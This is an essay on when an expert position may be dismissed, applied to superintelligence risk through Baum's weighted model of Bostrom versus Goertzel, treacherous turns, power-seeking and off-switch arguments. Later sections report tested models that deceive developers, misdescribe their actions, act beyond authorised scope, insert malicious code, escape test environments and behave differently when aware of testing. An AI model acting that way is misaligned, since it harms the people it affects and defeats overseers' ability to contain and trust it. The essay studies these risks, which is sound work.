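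According to Cottier, ridicule had scared away most of the people who might have pursued continental drift earlier. Ridicule wasn't the only cause of the delay, since much of the magnetic data came from sea-floor studies that the US Navy supported after the Second World War. Some of Wegener's contemporaries doubted him without dismissing him. The geologist Hans Cloos, for example, was sceptical of drift but still supplied him with geological facts.

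A few critics continued to reject continental drift after the evidence for it had come in. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* describes papers from 1974 that still cited the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys's claim that a law about how rock deforms was "fatal" to the idea of currents in the mantle.

### The Dartmouth plan and Dreyfus's criticism

The early history of AI is a harder case, because both sides were partly right. In 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals.

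Armstrong and colleagues think the plan would have seemed very reliable at the time. One of its organisers, Claude Shannon, had founded information theory, and another, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. The organisers knew from experience what computers could do, and they divided the problem sensibly into parts. Computers could already do mathematics that had required highly skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to think that understanding English would be harder. But Rochester's computer had only about nine kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of the human brain's processing was unnecessary.

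In a 1965 paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research and compared it to alchemy. He had no background in AI, and he contradicted and ridiculed the people who did. Armstrong and colleagues say that readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding his analysis somewhat implausible. They write that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than his by every reasonable measure, but that the reality was "completely opposite".

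Several of Dreyfus's points held up, and Armstrong and colleagues credit him with being right for the right reasons. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, because early successes in AI had repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty. He said good chess programs were still a long way off. He also saw that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that the ambiguity of ordinary language would be very hard for computers to handle.

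He went wrong when he treated these difficulties as limits. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that intelligent machines would eventually require something other than digital computers. By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess, translate most texts understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Since then, AI systems running on digital computers have proved more persuasive than champion debaters.

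This later progress also changes the verdict on Dartmouth. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks in the proposal. Machines now use language and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. The organisers badly underestimated how long this would take, but they were right that it was possible. Dreyfus recognised how difficult it would be but was wrong about the limit on what machines could do. An observer in 1965 who dismissed either side would therefore have rejected a correct claim.

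A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of this analysis, questions whether Dreyfus deserves much credit, because he always said no and someone who always says no will sometimes be right. If 75% of the items in a set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Armstrong replies that Dreyfus also got the reasons right. That is a good argument that the 1965 paper deserved attention, but the commenter is right that one success shows little about whether to trust Dreyfus's next prediction.

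The researchers of 1965 could have benefited from Dreyfus's paper without believing him. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the researchers should have accepted that some of it might be correct, and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued. That would have taken them very little effort.

### Keeping refuted arguments alive

People remember Wegener and Dreyfus because the rejected side turned out to be at least partly right. Armstrong and colleagues warn that predictions by outsiders are usually wrong, and most of the wrong ones are forgotten. So experts' ridicule of Wegener is a poor reason to believe someone else they ridicule. According to Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, Oreskes says that more than two dozen scientists did the key work on plate tectonics, and that many critics of climate science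 promote a "mythology" of the lone genius.

Some companies have profited from people's reluctance to dismiss a side. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) describes how the tobacco industry began spreading falsehoods in the 1950s to avoid regulation, and how fossil fuel and chemical companies later did the same. Tobacco companies could succeed without proving that smoking was safe, as long as they persuaded officials and the public that the science was unresolved, because many people think a government shouldn't regulate a product until scientists agree that it is harmful.

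Journalists who tried to be fair helped the side that was wrong. A programme that invites one guest from each side shows viewers an even split, whether the experts are divided 50 to 50 or 99 to 1. Baum says that journalists often covered "both sides" of whether tobacco causes cancer and whether humans are warming the planet, even when one side was clearly correct and the other had an obvious conflict of interest. Levy's warning about debating skill also applies to climate scientists who accept a televised debate. They may make matters worse, because professional deniers tend to be better debaters.

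The damage lasts after someone corrects the falsehood. In experiments that Baum describes, people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that none were present. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. An observer who repeatedly reads a refuted argument may similarly keep giving it weight out of habit.

The main harm of never dismissing a side is often delay. Suppose a product kills 10,000 people a year and a law would prevent half of those deaths. A legislature that waits ten years for the last dissenters to agree has allowed 50,000 deaths that it could have prevented. In the United States, a court found that nine tobacco companies and two trade organisations had conspired to deceive the public about the link between smoking and cancer. The case began in 1999, and an appeals court upheld the ruling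 in 2009, more than fifty years after the conspiracy started.

Medical evidence refuted the industry's arguments. The industry's money did not make them wrong, but it explains why people kept hearing them afterwards. An observer can therefore dismiss a refuted argument when its defenders only repeat it, and look again if they bring new evidence. If observers always reconsidered the same argument, anyone with enough money could keep a question open for as long as they liked.

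### What Baum says about sceptics of superintelligence

Seth Baum, the first author of the 2017 paper on expert disagreement, asked in 2018 whether something similar could happen with superintelligence. In *October Newsletter*, he introduces two papers on the subject, one about scepticism as a political tool and the other about ways to prevent and correct misinformation.

In the paper on politics, Baum distinguishes scepticism that aims at better understanding from public scepticism that aims at something else, such as avoiding regulation. He writes that much of the scepticism appears to be honest debate, and that he has found nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. He takes no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and allows that the sceptics may be right.

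Baum does see some hints of politics. He suspects that some AI researchers play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, since earlier hype ended in disappointment and budget cuts. He also mentions technology executives whose companies could benefit from weaker regulation, but he doesn't claim to know their motives. He worries more about the future, because many of the people who understand AI best work for companies that would profit from avoiding restrictions, and superintelligence is so uncertain that doubt about it would be easy to sustain.

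Critics also make the reverse accusation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence themselves do "very intentional political work", and that governments concentrate on speculative future systems. Baum acknowledges a similar possibility, that companies could express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

In his paper on misinformation, Baum separates claims that are clearly false from claims that nobody has yet resolved. His example of a clear falsehood comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that as far as he knew there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many fields), and that the concept was barely coherent. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. Baum's example of an unresolved question is whether AI would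 need to be conscious to be dangerous. One side must be wrong, so he counts that side's claims as misinformation too, although nobody yet knows which side it is.

That use of "misinformation" is too broad to help an observer. It would cover both the forces Wegener suggested and his opponents' land bridges, but nobody could have applied the label reliably at the time. An observer can reject Pinker's statement about the projects now, but that gives him no reason to reject sceptics who know about the projects and expect them to fail.

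Baum also suggests damaging the reputations of prominent people who spread misinformation, though he advises doing this selectively. Some evidence suggests it can work. When researchers warned a random group of American state legislators that fact-checkers could harm their reputations, those legislators made fewer false statements. But fear for their reputations also kept geologists away from continental drift. The method is much safer for a claim like Pinker's, which anyone can check against a list of projects, than for a forecast about what superintelligence would do.

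### Acting on a view one does not believe

An observer can reduce the cost of a wrong dismissal without giving up his judgement of the arguments. Suppose one side predicts a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units would halve it. If the observer's credence in the prediction is $p$, the precaution is worth its cost when

$$p \times 0.5 \times 1000 > 5,$$

which means when $p$ is above 1%. At a credence of 2%, the expected gain is 10 units, so he should pay the 5. At 0.5%, the expected gain is only 2.5 units, and he shouldn't.

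Someone who gives a prediction a 2% chance of being true can truthfully say that he doesn't believe it, but he would be making a mistake if he acted as though it were certainly false. Disbelieving a view doesn't by itself justify ignoring it when deciding what to do.

That justification can be hard to get. Suppose the observer is 95% sure that he has found a fatal flaw, and the conclusion would be certain if the argument were sound. His credence in the conclusion must then be at least 5%, five times the 1% at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. For his credence to fall below 1%, he would have to be more than 99% sure of the flaw and also think the conclusion very unlikely without the argument. Few observers can be that sure, given how often people in experiments saw flaws that weren't there.

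The calculation can also show where people with very different beliefs agree. With the same illustrative loss and precaution, the expected gain would be 100 units for the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group, at a credence of 20%, and 0.6 units for its sceptical group, at 0.12%. The groups would disagree about a precaution that costs 5 units, but both should accept one that costs half a unit.

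An observer who keeps a small credence in the warnings has to treat the promised benefits that a precaution might prevent in the same way. Suppose the precaution also has a 1% chance of blocking a technology worth 2,000 units. That adds an expected loss of 20 units, so the precaution is no longer worthwhile at a credence of 2%. If the observer gives only a 10% credence to the claim that the technology would be worth this much, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing, the added loss falls to 2 units and the precaution is worthwhile again. Baum points out that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so deciding not to build one could also end in disaster.

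### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

This arithmetic seems to let anyone justify anything. If the predicted loss were a billion units instead of 1,000, the same precaution would be worth taking at a credence of one in a hundred million. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but whatever small probability he gives to its being real, the stranger can name a harm large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

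One reply is that a bigger threat should usually be less believable. The stranger can easily name a larger number, but he gives no evidence that he can do a thousand times more harm. If the victim's credence in the threat falls at least as fast as the threat grows, the expected loss doesn't rise.

The victim should also consider that paying might encourage the stranger or fund the harm he threatens. If the victim has no more reason to expect paying to prevent the disaster than to cause it, the two possibilities cancel out and he is left with the cost of paying. The possibilities don't cancel out for a precaution when there is evidence that it would help more than it would hurt.

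These replies work against made-up threats. They don't fully solve the problem when there is some evidence for a very small risk of an enormous loss, as with the particle colliders. The observer then needs a good estimate of the probability, but may be unable to tell one in a million from one in a billion. This difficulty doesn't affect a credence of 2%. People insure their homes against less likely events, and their reasons for doing so don't depend on astronomical stakes.

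### Refusing to be moved by an argument

Sometimes an observer has good reason not to believe an argument even though they can't find its flaw. Scott Alexander defends this kind of disbelief in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different version of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

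Alexander stopped being persuaded after he read other cranks, several of whom seemed just as convincing but contradicted one another. At most one of ten incompatible theories can be true, so a reader who feels that each has been proved is wrong at least 90% of the time. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what the professors say. He reasons that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence and shouldn't change how confident he is.

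Alexander thinks most people are right to protect themselves in this way, because otherwise any clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, since many medical studies turn out to be wrong. But he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and uses this policy only in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

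So the right policy depends partly on the observer's job. An ordinary reader in 1930 could reasonably have trusted the geologists over Wegener, but a geologist who refused to look at the fossils would have been neglecting his work. Alexander's policy is also less useful when the experts are divided. A reader who finds both sides of the superintelligence dispute equally convincing has no settled expert opinion to fall back on. If he discounts the alarmed side's arguments because clever people can argue for anything, he has to discount the sceptics' arguments too.

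Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. By his own reasoning, he should keep his earlier credence, which may not be zero. If it was 2% before he heard the argument, it should still be 2% afterwards, and any precaution worth taking at 2% is still worth taking.

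## No weight or less weight: the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

Giving a side no weight instead of a little can change an observer's credence a lot or hardly at all. The model in which Baum and colleagues weigh Bostrom against Goertzel shows what determines the size of the change, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build general AI, replied in two long articles.

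In *Superintelligence*, an article named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence is probably possible, that it would follow human-level AI within years rather than decades, and that its behaviour would be very hard for people to predict. He doesn't accept that it would probably kill everyone. He thinks Bostrom's arguments show only that a disaster is possible, while the book's tone suggests that it is likely.

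### Three points of disagreement

The first disagreement is about deception. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI at first behaves well because it can do only simple, useful tasks. When it becomes smarter, it realises that its values differ from people's and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew, so it pretends to share their values. Once it is too strong to stop, it takes control and pursues its real goals.

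Goertzel doubts the middle stage because lies become complicated quickly, and people at that stage are still smarter than the AI and in charge of it. The AI would probably do something people dislike before it had learned both that they dislike it and how to fake good behaviour. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

Goertzel's objection works only if the AI has to lie while it is weak. He mentions another possibility from Bostrom's book, in which an AI keeps the same goal but discovers nastier ways to achieve it as it gets smarter. For example, an AI that wants to make people smile might tell them jokes until it learns how to paralyse their faces into a grin. Nobody could have caught it lying earlier, because jokes were the best method it knew.

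The second disagreement is about teaching an AI human values. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. Goertzel uses the term "difficulty thesis" for the claim that people might fail to give an AI the right values even if they tried hard and took strong precautions.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, points out that human happiness is complicated and context-dependent, but so are concepts in general. AI systems keep getting better at learning such concepts, so human values may be harder to learn than most things without being extraordinarily hard (the "weak difficulty thesis"). Baum and colleagues add that nearly every human has acceptable values and almost none could take over the world, so an AI may also find it easier to acquire good values than to take over the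 world. They admit that this may not hold for a mind very unlike ours.

The last disagreement is about whether an AI would keep its goals. Bostrom argues that an AI has a reason to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. An AI that started with bad goals would therefore tend to keep them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might come to share the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He doesn't promise that people would like the result. Such abstract values could allow ways of life we would find abhorrent, and an AI that started with good values might drift away from them.

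### The formula and the figures

Baum and colleagues break a catastrophe down into six conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. An AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent is possible.
2. Someone builds an AI that starts this process.
3. People fail to contain it before it can dominate the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It fails to give itself safe goals.
6. No other agent, such as another AI, deters it from acting on its goals.

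The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set conditions 1, 2 and 6 to a probability of 1, because Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute, as they describe it, doesn't concern them. For each of the others, they take a weighted average of the two positions:

$$P = \prod_{n=3}^{5}\left(W_{nB}P_{nB} + W_{nG}P_{nG}\right)$$

Here $P_{nB}$ is the probability of condition $n$ if Bostrom is right on the relevant point, and $W_{nB}$ is the weight an observer gives to his position. $P_{nG}$ and $W_{nG}$ are the corresponding values for Goertzel, and the two weights sum to 1.

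| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

The probabilities are Baum and colleagues' estimates of what follows from each man's position. The weights express their own opinion of the arguments.

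They gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1 for two reasons. AI systems in 2017 could learn to recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They also thought an AI would probably misbehave long before it could deceive anyone, leaving plenty of time to contain it. The two probabilities of failed containment are close because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves.

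Face recognition was also why they favoured Goertzel on human values, since it suggested that AI could learn complicated things. They still gave Bostrom 0.3 because values might be far harder to learn than faces. They found Bostrom's argument that goals last compelling as a description of a general tendency. They saw no reason to expect all AIs to end up with the same values, since an agent's values come mainly from its design and surroundings.

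Multiplying the three averages gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.25. Weighting both men equally on every point gives 0.26. Bostrom's positions alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's alone give 0.10.

Compared with equal weights, Baum and colleagues favour Goertzel on two points, which lowers the result, and Bostrom on one, which raises it. These effects happen to nearly cancel out, so the closeness of 0.25 and 0.26 doesn't show that the weights hardly matter.

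### What dismissing a position changes

To dismiss a man on one point, an observer sets his weight there to 0 and the other man's to 1. If he leaves the weights on the other two points alone, he gets these results, compared with 0.25 before the dismissal:

| Point of disagreement | Bostrom dismissed | Goertzel dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI could hide bad values | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| How hard it is to give an AI human values | 0.18 | 0.42 |
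| Whether an AI keeps its goals | 0.14 | 0.27 |

If the observer dismisses Bostrom on a point, the weighted average for that point changes by

$$W_{nB}\,(P_{nG} - P_{nB}),$$

which is the weight he takes away multiplied by the gap between the two positions. On deception, he takes a weight of 0.1 from Bostrom and the gap is 0.1, so the average falls by only 0.01. On human values, he takes away 0.3 and the gap is 0.5, so it falls by 0.15.

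Dismissing Bostrom's position on whether goals last would lower the result the most, but Baum and colleagues give that position a weight of 0.9. Observers are more likely to dismiss a position they already consider weak. The weakest positions here are Bostrom's on deception and Goertzel's on whether goals last, each with a weight of 0.1. Dismissing either changes the result by less than 0.02, so an observer who already gives them this little weight would gain very little by proving that they deserve none.

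A small weight on the higher estimate matters much more when the other estimate is close to zero. An observer who gives equal weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group, at 20%, and its sceptical group, at 0.12%, gets an estimate of about 10%. Dismissing the sceptics would double that estimate, while dismissing the concerned group would reduce it to less than an eightieth of its value. Even a weight of 1% on the concerned group would leave him at about 0.32%, nearly three times the sceptics' figure.

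This is a general feature of weighted averages. If an observer gives the higher estimate a weight of $w$, dismissing the lower one can multiply his result by at most $1/w$. But dismissing the higher estimate can divide his result by almost any number, if the lower one is small enough. So an observer needs to be especially sure that a warning deserves no weight before he dismisses it completely instead of discounting it.

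The formula also gives Goertzel all the weight that Bostrom loses, although a flaw in Bostrom's argument doesn't show that Goertzel is right. An observer who finds a fatal flaw in Bostrom's argument about human values, but doesn't know what to replace it with, might assign the freed weight of 0.3 to a probability of 0.65, halfway between the two men's figures. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 0.22 instead of 0.18.

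### How far to trust the numbers

Baum and colleagues say they made these estimates with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also say the probabilities would vary between AIs, depending on how and how carefully each was built.

They think 0.25 is probably too high, because it is far from certain that anyone will build an AI that starts to improve itself. If the chance of that were 0.2 instead of 1, the result would be about 0.05. The relative effect of a dismissal would stay the same, so dismissing Bostrom on human values would still lower the result by about 27%.

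Both men could also be wrong. Baum and colleagues write that other positions could move the result to almost any value between 0 and 1. How far it moves depends on the weight they get. If an observer reserves a weight of 0.2 on each point for positions nobody has thought of, and knows nothing about what they imply, his result could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.36.

Another problem is that the formula averages each point separately, as if being right about one had no bearing on the others. If instead one man is right about everything, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be that man, the probability is the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31, not 0.26. The points probably are connected to some extent, because an AI that could hide its values could also hide the fact that people had failed to teach it theirs.

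Goertzel's own estimate does little to check the figure of 0.10. In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asks him for his probability of doom. Goertzel answers "π percent" because pi is a nice number, and says that nobody has a rational way to estimate the probability.

### Evidence about deception since 2017

Goertzel suggested in 2015 that researchers could study treacherous turns by experimenting on AI systems below human level. Recent safety tests have done something similar.

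In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the system behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that it did worse on two safety evaluations that the original news report didn't name, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the problem was.

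Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier system, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to insert malicious code into their projects. Without being asked to, it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests.

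AI systems can now deceive people, so the first reason for giving the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1 no longer holds. This helps Bostrom's position somewhat, but an AI that lies about how it did a task, or uses a fake account to finish one, may have no hidden long-term goal. None of these reports shows that an AI was behaving well only until it became strong enough to rebel.

Someone who agrees with Goertzel could point out that the testers caught both systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior exposed it before its release and OpenAI withheld it, much as the sordid stumble predicts. But people hear only about the deceptions that someone discovers, so these cases don't show how many go undetected. A better test would be to train an AI to hide a goal and measure how often researchers who don't know the goal can find it.

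Discovery also has to come early enough. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes several cases in which OpenAI's systems escaped their test environments and broke into outside services, including Australia's public health insurance system. Rai reports that OpenAI may still uncover more incidents. In these cases people noticed the misbehaviour only after containment had failed. The systems were far too weak to dominate the world, so OpenAI could still respond by pausing training on its most capable systems. But Baum and colleagues had expected people to notice problems well before an AI could do much harm.

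Test results are even harder to interpret when an AI can tell that it is being tested. According to Eastern Eye, the institute said that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour. If the system attacked because it thought that nobody would get hurt, the tests exaggerate how often it would attack in real life. But an AI with bad goals could use the same ability to behave well during tests and badly afterwards, which is what the treacherous turn requires.

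This evidence justifies giving Bostrom's position on deception more weight than 0.1, though it doesn't show how much more. Raising the weight to 0.5 increases the probability of catastrophe only from 0.25 to 0.27, because Baum and colleagues put the two positions just 0.1 apart. An observer who thinks early detection is crucial to containment should question this gap. If containment would fail with a probability of 0.9 when an AI can hide its values and 0.3 when it can't, dismissing Goertzel on deception would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.45, and dismissing Bostrom would put it at 0.15.

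### Evidence about learning human values

Goertzel has become more confident that AI can learn human values. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, he says that training can meaningfully influence how language models behave, and that this hints that teaching them values is feasible. OpenAI is less confident. In a report quoted by Engadget, it says the industry hasn't solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

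The tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest a weakness in the argument from face recognition. According to Eastern Eye, the system sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless. Success at recognising faces is a much stronger reason to expect that AI can learn what people value than to expect that it will care about those values, and the difficulty thesis is about whether it will care.

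Goertzel's optimism also depends on how people build and teach the AI. The second of his two articles, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through interaction and experience while its intelligence grows towards the human level. He describes this idea as far from proven. In the interview with Shapira, he compares teaching an AI to raising children, and says he has succeeded with his three adult children. Shapira answers that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agrees that the capacity for compassion is inborn, and says that engineers would have to build something equivalent into an AI.

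Goertzel adds that the mainstream AI industry isn't doing this. So even an observer who fully agrees with him shouldn't assume that the 0.4 chance of failure in the formula applies to the systems that large companies are building now. If the observer moves to equal weights on this point alone, the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

### Goertzel's later view of whether goals last

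Bostrom's worry about lasting goals matters because he thinks an intelligent AI could start with almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis is probably true in principle but misleading, because what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely to occur.

If superintelligent minds tended to converge on compassionate values, a bad starting goal would be less dangerous. But Goertzel said in the same interview that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI which "starts off kind of nasty" would probably become compassionate. His failure supports Baum and colleagues' decision to give convergence a weight of only 0.1. It is also a better reason to discount the idea than an opponent's objection would be, because Goertzel would like the idea to be true.

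Goertzel has moved closer to Bostrom in another way. In 2015 he thought that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. He now believes he has a mathematical argument that a suitably designed superintelligence would probably keep its compassionate goals. He couldn't prove the same for an AI only about as intelligent as a human, because it would be less able to predict the effects of changing itself.

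If an AI's goals tend to last, its starting goals matter more. Suppose an observer dismisses convergence completely and keeps Baum and colleagues' figures for containment. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.19 if Goertzel is right about how hard it is to give an AI human values, and 0.44 if Bostrom is.

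## Arguments for and against danger from superintelligence, tested for flaws

The weights that Baum and colleagues gave to Bostrom and Goertzel are judgements about arguments, so an observer who doubts the weights has to examine the arguments. Six come up repeatedly. Sceptics say that worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms, that people could switch a dangerous machine off, and that current methods will never produce superintelligence. Alarmed experts say that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to seek power, that high intelligence is compatible with terrible goals, and that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Whether a flaw in one of these arguments matters depends on what people are using the argument to prove.

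### Distraction from present harms

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn remarks like hers into an explicit argument. The argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

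Even if all of this is true, it doesn't change the chance that a superintelligence would kill people, because none of the premises is about what a superintelligence would do. Similarly, a hospital's cancer campaign may take money from knee patients without making anyone's tumour less dangerous. The distraction argument is therefore fatally flawed as an argument that the danger is small. Mitchell doesn't rely on it for that, since she separately calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative.

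The argument makes more sense as a claim about priorities. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis in which interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady.

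This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator who makes companies remove bias from their training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. So the claim about priorities is disputed, and an observer can accept it without changing how likely he thinks the danger is.

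### Switching the machine off

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded to the idea of extinction by AI by asking, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Many experts find this kind of answer plausible. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly.

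Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Because people can intervene at each point, they can prevent the disaster.

This conclusion covers only what people can do, but the dispute is over whether they will do it. Drivers can brake before every bend, but some don't and are killed. Many alarmed experts agree that people could stop in time, which is why they campaign for stopping. To show that the danger is small, the argument also needs the premise that people will notice the threat and act on it at one or more checkpoints.

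Having several checkpoints gives less protection if a single cause can defeat many of them at once. If each of the five independently stops half of all threats, only about 3% of threats get past them all. But fierce competition between companies might stop anyone from acting at any of them. If there is a 20% chance of something like that, more than 20% of threats get through, however many checkpoints there are.

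Swoboda and colleagues doubt the early checkpoints because developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and because competition discourages caution. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, is affiliated with that institute.) They doubt the later checkpoints because a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, break into computer systems, or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

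The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on inferring, from the definition of superintelligence, that it would probably find a way around any defence. But a system can be far better than people at a task and still sometimes fail at it, just as the best chess player in the world loses from a hopeless position. The argument therefore shows that the off switch might fail, which is enough to refute the claim that it would always work, but it doesn't show that the switch would fail.

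LeCun's claim that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly could help repair the sceptics' off-switch argument. If he is right, people will have years of practice at catching and stopping weaker systems. The record for 2026 is mixed. When OpenAI's systems escaped from their test environments, the company paused work on its most capable models, but only after the systems had broken into outside services. The flaw in the argument can therefore be repaired, but the repair depends on how gradual progress turns out to be.

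### Whether almost any goal leads to power-seeking

Some sceptics think that the off switch will hardly matter, because engineers can simply leave out any drive for power. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. The alarmed side's best-known argument says that nobody has to put such a drive in. Omohundro's chess computer was an early version of it. Swoboda and colleagues state the general form, called instrumental convergence, and conclude that an AI "would likely prioritize its own continued operation" whatever its purpose. Written out, the argument goes like this:

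1. An AI agent has some final goal.
2. For almost any final goal, the agent is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on and has more money, computing power and influence.
3. A capable agent does whatever makes success more likely.
4. So a capable agent with almost any goal will resist being switched off and will gather power.

The argument goes wrong in its third line, because a resource can be useful for a goal without being worth the time and risk of getting it. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel by five o'clock. It does better if nobody switches it off before five, and owning the local power station would protect it against a power cut. But seizing a power station takes longer than delivering a parcel and would make people much keener to stop the robot, so it would be a bad plan even for a robot with no scruples.

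The argument works better for a large, open-ended goal. An agent told to make a company as profitable as possible over twenty years has time to benefit from extra power, and always has a use for more. If it also has a good chance of getting away with taking power, and cares little about staying within its instructions, it follows that the agent would seek power. This narrower argument no longer covers "almost any goal", and it leaves open whether companies will build such agents. They have an obvious commercial reason to want agents that can work on long projects.

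The repaired argument also answers the sceptics' proposal to leave out the drive for power. An engineer who gives an agent a twenty-year goal gives it a reason to seek power, even if he never mentions power. He can add limits, such as an instruction to accept being switched off. The argument doesn't show that such limits must fail, but GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks show that an agent can ignore some of them.

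### Intelligence and good values

Mitchell has another reason for doubting that a superintelligence would be dangerous. She said in the same interview, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on it to care about them.

Alarmed experts combine the thesis that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal with the claim that people will lose control of AI if it becomes far more intelligent than they are. They conclude that people could lose control to an AI whose goals are deadly to them.

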